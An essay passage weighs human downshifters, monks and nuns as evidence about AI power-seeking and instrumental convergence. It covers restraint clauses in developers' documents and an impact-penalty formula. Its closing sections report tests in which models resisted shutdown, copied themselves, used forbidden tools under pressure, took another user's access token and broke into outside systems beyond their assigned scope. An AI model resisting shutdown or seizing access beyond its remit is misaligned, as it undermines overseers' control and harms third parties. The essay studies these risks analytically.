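Of the British downshifters, 30% stopped paid work, 22% cut their hours, 20% changed careers, 12% went back to study and 11% took a lower-paid job. Hamilton estimates that their incomes fell by 40% on average. About a third said their main reason was to spend more time with their families, and 18% wanted more control and personal fulfilment. Only 5% mainly wanted a less materialistic or greener way of life.

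Writers on the movement tend to give loftier reasons. Simplicity Collective's *What is Voluntary Simplicity?* rejects high consumption because it damages the planet, is unethical while others are in need, and can't give life meaning. UNCW's *Escape From Consumer Culture*, a set of course notes on Schor's work, says she distinguished people who think like this from ordinary downshifters. Downshifters trade money for time, whereas simple livers stop connecting their spending with their self-worth.

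Free time, like money, is useful for almost any goal. A father who cuts his work to three days a week can use the other two to be with his children, write a novel or run for the town council. Most downshifters are therefore not an exception to instrumental convergence, because they have exchanged one all-purpose means for another, which makes sense if they are short of time.

Most of them also still want the money. In Britain, 39% were happy with the change and didn't miss the income, while 37% were happy but missed it. Another 15% were happy but had found the loss very hard, and 6% were unhappy. In the 2004 American poll, 23% were happier and didn't miss the money, 60% were happier but missed it to some degree, and 10% regretted the change. Gandhi was right that people keep wanting what they give up, but few of these people seem to regret their choice.

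### Whether simplifiers are happier

People who identify with the movement report even better results. In 2012 Samuel Alexander and Simon Ussher published an online survey of 2,268 people in several countries who were living more simply or trying to. About 87% said they were happier than before, and almost nobody said they were less happy. But people who had tried simple living and disliked it had little reason to respond.

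Kirk Warren Brown and Tim Kasser (2005) compared 200 Americans who called themselves voluntary simplifiers with 200 others matched by sex, area and approximate age. The simplifiers were more satisfied with their lives, although *Wellbeing in voluntary simplicity*, by Rich, Hanna and colleagues, cites the study as evidence that simplifiers usually earn less than other people. Once Brown and Kasser took account of people's values and how attentive they were to their own experience, living simply was linked to greener behaviour but no longer to greater happiness. So caring little about wealth may matter more for happiness than living on less.

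Joshua Hook and colleagues (2021) reviewed 23 studies and found that voluntary simplicity and well-being consistently went together. Most such studies survey people only once, so they can't show which causes the other. People who are already content may find it easier to live on less. To find out, researchers would need to survey people before they cut their incomes and again several years later.

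A survey that didn't specifically recruit simplifiers found almost no difference in life satisfaction between them and other people. *Understanding the downshifting phenomenon* (Chhetri, Stimson and Western, 2009) classed about 28% of people in south-east Queensland as downshifters. The World Database of Happiness entry *Study Chhetri et al. (2009)* gives their average life satisfaction as 4.18 out of 5, compared with 4.19 for everyone else, after adjusting for differences such as education and employment. Happier simplifiers may be more likely to join a movement and answer its questionnaires.

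### How much is enough

Many people who want to retire early aim to save 25 times their yearly spending, a rule based on research that the financial planner William Bengen published in 1994. He found that an American retiree who withdrew 4% of her savings in the first year, and then the same amount adjusted for inflation, would not have run out of money within 30 years in any period he examined. Since 4% is one twenty-fifth, someone who spends 20,000 a year needs 500,000, and someone who spends 40,000 needs 1,000,000.

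People who spend less also reach their target sooner. Suppose Anna and Beth each take home 50,000 a year and earn 5% above inflation on their savings. Anna spends 40,000 and saves 10,000, so she reaches her target of a million in about 37 years. Beth spends 20,000 and saves 30,000, so she reaches her target of half a million in a little over 12 years.

At that point Beth has about three times as much money as Anna because she wants less, just as thrift enriched the abbeys that saved part of their income. She can also stop at a smaller sum, but until she reaches it she has the usual reasons to seek money, and she accumulates it faster.

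She may not stop even then. Bengen's figures cover 30 years, but if Beth retires at 35 she may live for another 60. She might feel safer withdrawing 3% a year, which would require savings of about 667,000, or 2.5%, which would require 800,000. No sum would make her completely safe, because markets can crash and she may need expensive care. Bostrom's agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips is in a similar position, because it can always use more resources to check the count. People in the early-retirement movement joke about "one more year syndrome", in which people keep working after they reach their savings target.

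Beth can stop because each extra year at work takes a year from her retirement. Suppose running out of money would spoil 20 years of her life, and another year of work would reduce the chance of that from 10% to 4%. Working that year would spare her 1.2 bad years on average (20 × 0.06), slightly more than the year she gives up, so it is just worth working. If the next year would only reduce the chance from 4% to 2%, it would spare her 0.4 of a year on average, and she should retire.

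The paperclip agent never reaches this point because it has nothing else to do with its time. So Beth stops because she wants free time, not just because she wants little. If someone offered her another 100,000 for nothing, she would still have a reason to take it.

Living cheaply doesn't always mean wanting little, either. Joe Dominguez left Wall Street at 31 and lived frugally on his savings. He and Vicki Robin later wrote *Your Money or Your Life*, a popular guide to doing the same, and gave the proceeds to charity. He limited his spending on himself, but money was still useful for what he wanted to happen in the world. Some people take high-paid jobs, live on a fraction of their salaries and donate the rest, much as John Wesley advised. They may need little for themselves, but they can always use more money because there are always more people to help.

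### Who can afford to want less

Critics say that voluntary simplicity is for people who already have savings, a good education and a safety net. Rich and colleagues note that researchers describe simplifiers as highly educated and middle-class, and 69% of Schor's downshifters had at least some college education. A lawyer who moves to a cottage can go back to practising law if she gets ill or bored, but a cleaner who gives up a permanent contract may never get another. Even if the lawyer has no savings, she still has her degree and her contacts, so she has given up income but kept most of her power to earn it.

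Hamilton found downshifters in every social grade, including 27% of managers and professionals and 23% of people on long-term benefits, which casts doubt on the idea that only comfortable people downshift. In Australia, the share was 28% in households with incomes below $30,000 and 21% in those above $60,000. However, both surveys recorded people's circumstances after they downshifted, so some of the poorer downshifters may have been well off before. A survey would need to ask what people earned before downshifting to settle this.

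Simplifiers on low incomes can also argue that they need simplicity more than the rich do. A warehouse worker may have no way to get a £2,000 raise, but he may save as much if he finds he can do without a car.

The evidence supports the critics more strongly on how people fare after downshifting. Among Australian downshifters with high incomes, 46% didn't miss the extra money at all, compared with 20% of those on low incomes. In the low-income group, 16% were unhappy with the change, compared with 9% of all downshifters. People who end up on low incomes find the change harder, whatever they earned before.

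They are also right about the safety net. IISD's *American Attitudes about Materialism, Consumption and the Environment* notes that the people in the Harwood Group's survey wanted financial security as well as less materialistic lives. Schor herself says that a large-scale move to shorter hours would require affordable education and health care, and public systems that give everyone basic security.

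This is because pooling risk reduces how much each person needs to save. Suppose each of 100 people has a 1% chance this year of needing medical treatment that costs 100,000. Someone who relies on her own savings needs 100,000 to be safe. If all 100 people share the risk, a common fund of 400,000, or 4,000 each, will cover every bill in all but about one year in 300.

A national health service pays for medical care across a whole country, so a British downshifter can have much smaller savings than an American one and be equally safe from medical bills. A convent's endowment gives a nun similar security. Both the downshifter and the nun still need security, but they can own less because a larger group holds the means to provide it.

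### Money one doesn't need and money one may not have

Suppose an uncle leaves £300,000 each to a part-time librarian and to one of Clare's sisters. The librarian has turned down overtime for years because she likes her free afternoons. She will almost certainly take the money, since she can accept it without giving up any afternoons and it might let her work one day less. The sister will refuse it because owning it would defeat her goal.

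The two women also respond in opposite ways when their goals become more demanding. If the librarian wants to be nearly certain of keeping her free afternoons until she dies, she needs a larger pension, a paid-off house and perhaps a rich country with a stable government. The more the sister cares about poverty, the more kinds of property she refuses. Like Clare, she may still want protection from popes who try to make her own property, but she has no use for the pension.

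The librarian's modest goal gives her no reason to refuse power she doesn't need. She might decline a seat on the town council because the meetings are in the afternoon, but accept it if they are moved to the evening.

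## Whether human renouncers are evidence about artificial agents

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) examined five famous predictions in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. One was Omohundro's claim that advanced AI systems will seek power, resources and survival unless somebody designs them not to. *AI prediction case study 5* uses people as possible counterexamples to this claim because nobody could experiment on a superintelligent machine.

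Armstrong and colleagues assume that an AI could have any motivation a person can have. Many people turn down high-powered careers. Some even refuse to sharpen their minds, like the Puritan John Cotton, who warned that learning and wit made a person fitter to serve Satan. If almost any agent would develop Omohundro's drives, then either superintelligent AIs would typically have different motives from a large part of humanity, or these people would develop the drives if they became superintelligent. Armstrong and colleagues thought this might well be true, but found no real evidence for it in Omohundro's paper.

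A commenter replied that people have good reasons to stop improving themselves that machines lack: learning takes years, minds get slower with age, and life is short. Those reasons explain why a forty-year-old might not start a doctorate, but they don't explain why Agnes of Prague kept refusing the hospital's revenues, which she could have accepted without any effort.

We can't test whether superintelligence would have changed Agnes. But if she wanted poverty for its own sake, greater intelligence would only have made her better at staying poor. Anyone who thinks AIs will have the drives by default must therefore hold that AIs will typically differ from her. That may well be true, but it is a claim about where AIs get their goals, and it doesn't follow from their intelligence.

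### What monks never had to refuse

Renouncers are rare. About 590,000 women belonged to Catholic religious orders in 2023, roughly one Catholic in 2,400. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, point out that we can safely predict that a random person values health and wealth, even though some people don't. But developers don't choose a machine's goals by picking a person at random, so the rarity of human renouncers matters less if someone is trying to build a machine that renounces wealth and power.

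Renouncers also depend on other people to protect and provide for them. Popes held the friars' property for them, and a strict Buddhist monk eats food his neighbours cook for him. A language model today similarly depends on a company that pays for its electricity and keeps it running. A machine that could look after itself better than any company could, or that expected the company to replace it, would be in a different position, and monks are weak evidence of what it would do.

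The most important difference is how much power was available. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent that maximises expected utility can't do better than absolute power, because it can then bring about whatever outcome it likes best. Such an agent would find nearly absolute power nearly as attractive. In a world of many rivals, by contrast, seeking power is risky and may deprive an agent of things it wants, such as a quiet private life. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may predict rather little in that world and much more for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power.

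Suppose an agent values its present life at 0.9, absolute power at 1, and a failed attempt to gain power at 0. It should make the attempt only if its chance of success is above 90%. An agent that values its present life at 0.05 should try if the chance is above 5%. A contented monk is like the first agent, so he might leave power alone because he has a good life and poor odds. That reason would no longer hold if his chance of success rose to 95%.

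A monk might not seek power because his odds of gaining it are poor, or because his goal forbids it, whatever the odds. If a monk wants never to have held power, nobody can offer him absolute power in Tarsney's sense, because accepting it would rule out the outcome he likes best. The two kinds of monk behave alike as long as the odds are poor, as they were for nearly all monks in history.

The hermit Pietro da Morrone came closer than most renouncers to being given great power. In July 1294, after more than two years without a pope, the cardinals elected him. As Celestine V he lived in a small cell inside the royal castle at Naples, gave privileges to the order he had founded, and resigned after five months. He clearly didn't want to keep the office. But a medieval pope's power was limited, and the king of Naples largely controlled this one, so his resignation is weak evidence about what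 he would have done with power he could use freely.

### Goals about oneself and mixed motives

Häggström examined four criticisms of Omohundro and Bostrom's framework. Two are relevant to ascetics, one about goals that refer to the agent itself and the other about the messiness of human motives. He judged the four criticisms "far from conclusive" but thought they justified some caution about the framework's predictions.

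Bostrom's own example of a troublesome goal is a superintelligence whose final goal is to be stupid. Miller and colleagues treat this as an exception to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. An agent with this goal wouldn't stay superintelligent for long. A wish to be poor doesn't undermine itself like this, because a very intelligent agent can own nothing. But a wish to have no power at all does, because intelligence is a kind of power. A machine that wanted to be powerless would do best to make itself stupid or get itself switched off. A useful machine can therefore refuse only particular kinds of power, as people do when they take vows.

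*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) criticises stories about hostile AI for assuming that a single overriding goal determines everything else the agent seeks. People have many goals that don't fit together well, and the paper considers this an advantage because having them helps people adapt to circumstances nobody could have predicted. The paper also notes that the texts language models train on express a great diversity of human goals and values.

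A language model is more like a person than Omohundro's chess robot was in having mixed motives, which makes human evidence more relevant to it. But its training text includes the memoirs of generals along with the Rule of Saint Benedict, and most of what people write is by and about people who want money. Mixed motives also make restraint less dependable. Gandhi kept to his idea of celibacy when it lost him support, but he also used his fasts to get his way, and it would have been hard to predict from his vows alone whether he would next give up influence or use it.

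A machine might also take up restraint for the sake of influence. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip-making AI that rewrites its own goals so that its programmers will trust it. The change is real, so when the AI later becomes strong enough to turn everyone into paperclips, it no longer wants to. It is something like a monk who takes a vow for the standing it brings and then comes to mean it. But an AI has this reason to change only if others can at least partly see its goals and it cares how they treat it. An AI that quickly became far more powerful than everyone else wouldn't care, so it would have the least reason to restrain itself for the sake of trust, even though that is when people would most need its restraint. Häggström (2020), in *New AI paper with James Miller and Roman Yampolskiy*, quotes the paper's abstract, which adds that nothing in the analysis weakens the arguments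 about the risks of AI.

### What the power-seeking theorems leave out

An AI doesn't have to be ascetic to be harmless. In his 2026 paper, Thorstad restates the instrumental convergence thesis in the form that the argument for danger requires: a wide range of agents would pursue certain means so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power. Hardly anyone wants to rule the world, so ordinary people are already exceptions to this strong version, and refuting it doesn't require ascetics such as Clare of Assisi.

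*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) raises several objections to attempts to prove something like the strong version mathematically. The theorems describe agents wise enough to defeat humanity, yet model them with methods too simple to capture human thought. They assume almost nothing about the people who design the agents, although we want to know what will happen given the designers' choices. They also leave out moral understanding, which even existing language models show to some degree.

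Human renouncers best support the objection about designers. Convents try to teach novices to love poverty, and send away those who don't learn to. Whether a machine will seek power likewise depends a good deal on how well its makers can teach it not to.

To illustrate moral understanding, Thorstad told GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that it understood the problem, but weak evidence about what a model would do while working on a task, just as a friar could explain the vow of poverty well and still break it.

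### Bad rules and rules that fail to take hold

A developer who tries to give a machine a goal that forbids power may choose the wrong type of goal, or the machine may never acquire the goal. To tell which happened, we can ask whether a machine that followed the chosen goal perfectly would still gather power.

Thorstad describes two simple agents that show the difference between setting a bad goal and failing to learn a good one. One was rewarded for having few unwatered tomatoes in sight, and learned to put a bucket over its head. It did exactly what it was rewarded for, so the goal was at fault. The other was supposed to learn to open chests with keys, but in a place with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. The intended goal was good, but the agent had learned to pursue the means for their own sake, as a miser pursues money. Thorstad doubts that a system trained on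 most of human knowledge would make such a crude mistake.

The same test works for monks. Upananda broke the spirit of a sound rule when he asked for a coin in place of his meat. The Franciscans could keep their rule against ownership to the letter and still control many houses.

### Restraint clauses in developers' documents

The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which sets out how the company's models should behave, forbids the model to pursue certain aims as ends in themselves, including self-preservation, evading shutdown, and accumulating computing power, data, credentials or other resources. This clause alone misses most of instrumental convergence, since Bostrom's worry was that agents would seek these things as means. Another part of the document covers means better by requiring a model that works on its own to stay within a scope agreed with the user. That scope can include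 which subgoals the model may pursue, what side effects are acceptable and when it must stop.

These clauses constrain what the model does now, without giving it the goal of bringing about a world in which AI systems have few resources. Under the document, the model should not even try to benefit humanity directly unless someone instructs it to. Under the Vatican's code, by contrast, nuns are to work for the salvation of the world, an aim for which money and influence would always be useful.

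Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says the model should not seek or keep power in unauthorised ways and should be willing to refuse power that nobody should give it. It also absolutely prohibits a few actions, such as helping anyone seize illegitimate control over society. According to the document, these prohibitions restrict the model's own actions and aren't goals for it to promote. The model should obey a prohibition even if doing so would lead someone to retrain it to break that prohibition later.

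The man who won't tell one lie about his back to avoid a job full of lies makes the same choice. Anthropic says it treats the prohibitions this way because doing so makes the model more predictable and reliable, though it gives awkward results in some unusual cases. Constraints have another advantage, because a model with a record aim would have a reason to resist retraining, and therefore to seek power over its own future. The rest of the document relies more on judgement and character. The model gives very high priority to not undermining human oversight, but weighs most other considerations against each other, as the guest master does when he tries to be hospitable.

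Both companies forbid unauthorised power, so their documents resemble Benedict's Rule more than Clare's. A monk may have a pen if the abbot gives him one, and similarly a model may have a thousand computers if its developer allows it. Even a perfectly obedient model could therefore control many resources, and the people who authorise it would have still more power. Better training wouldn't remove this limit, because it comes from the type of goal.

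### Attainable utility preservation

Researchers have also tried to put restraint into the mathematics of an agent's goal. Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed a penalty in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020). Besides its main task, the agent gets a list of side goals, which can be random. It loses reward whenever an act changes how well it could achieve them, compared with doing nothing at that moment:

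R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| ÷ Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R(s, a) is the ordinary reward for doing a in situation s, and R′ is the reward after the penalty. Qᵢ measures how much of side goal i the agent could still achieve after an act, ∅ means doing nothing, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Both sums run over all the side goals.

Suppose a machine that delivers parcels could borrow a master key. If it does nothing, it could score 4, 5 and 1 on three side goals. With the key, it could score 8, 7 and 1. The changes add up to 6, which is divided by the original total of 10 to give a penalty of 0.6 when λ is 1. If the key would speed up deliveries by 0.4, the machine leaves it alone. If λ is 0.5, the penalty falls to 0.3 and the machine takes the key.

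The formula counts losses of ability as well as gains, so the agent isn't quite an ascetic. If the machine already had the key, handing it back would also change its ability to achieve its side goals by 6, out of a total of 16, for a penalty of about 0.38. An agent like this prefers to keep roughly the power it has. By the same standard, Francis of Assisi would have received a large penalty for giving away everything he owned.

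The penalties also add up over the agent's future, so in principle it may accept a small penalty now to avoid a larger one later. In that respect the formula is closer to a record aim than to a constraint, though it attaches a penalty to each breach.

In small simulated worlds, agents with this penalty completed their tasks without disabling their off switch, even when the side goals were random. But Stuart Armstrong later pointed out that the formula measures only what the agent itself could achieve, so the penalty can stay low while another machine, which the agent built and which works for it, becomes powerful. Innocent IV's offer to the Franciscans had the same weakness, because the friars would have owned nothing but could have appointed and dismissed the managers who looked after the property. An agent can minimise the penalty perfectly and still have this kind of power, so the fault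 is in the goal rather than the training.

### How language-model agents behave in tests

Tests of real models mostly reveal the other kind of failure. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (Yufei He and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models would pursue means that nobody had asked for. In one case, a model told to make money tried to copy itself. Models trained directly by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, did such things more often than models trained mainly on human preferences. The tasks were made up, though, and a model may behave differently when it can actually achieve its goal.

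Another 2025 benchmark, *PropensityBench*, tested whether agents keep a rule about means. It gave them safe and forbidden tools, then applied pressure such as deadlines or threatened losses. On average, models used the forbidden tools in about 19% of cases without pressure and about 47% under heavy pressure. An agent that breaks a rule to meet a deadline is treating the rule as a preference to weigh against other goals. The models had usually been given the rule, so the result points more to a failure to make it binding than to a bad rule.

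In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Palisade Research gave models simple problems to solve and warned them that they would be shut down before they had finished. Several models sometimes prevented the shutdown, even when the instructions told them not to interfere. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind had examined an earlier version of the experiment and found that the resistance disappeared in the models they tested once the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems. At least some of the models had apparently resisted because they treated the task as the more important instruction, not because they valued staying on for its own sake.

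Developers have found the same kind of overreach in their own models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) describes a model that lacked the login it needed for a routine software task. It found and used an access token that it had identified as another user's. The model took the credential it needed for the job and did not collect others for later, as Bostrom would expect of an agent with a small goal and no firm rule against theft.

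A much larger case followed in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. It concluded that they seemed to be acting mainly to find out how the test scored them. Passing a test is a limited goal, but it led hundreds of agents to seek access that nobody had given them. This supports the critics who argued that a planner can seek power even when its task is modest. It is also evidence against relying on small goals without a rule about which means are allowed.

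More capable models don't necessarily overreach less. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. With OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off, the model carried out an unrequested simulated attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The simulation gave the models an opportunity that ordinary users wouldn't, so these rates aren't estimates of how often either model would do this in normal use.

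Also in September 2026, Reuters reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the public release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope. OpenAI had failed to instil the rule reliably, but it could see that failure and hold the model back. A failure in the goal itself would be much harder to notice, because a model that keeps a badly chosen rule passes every test of whether it keeps the rule.
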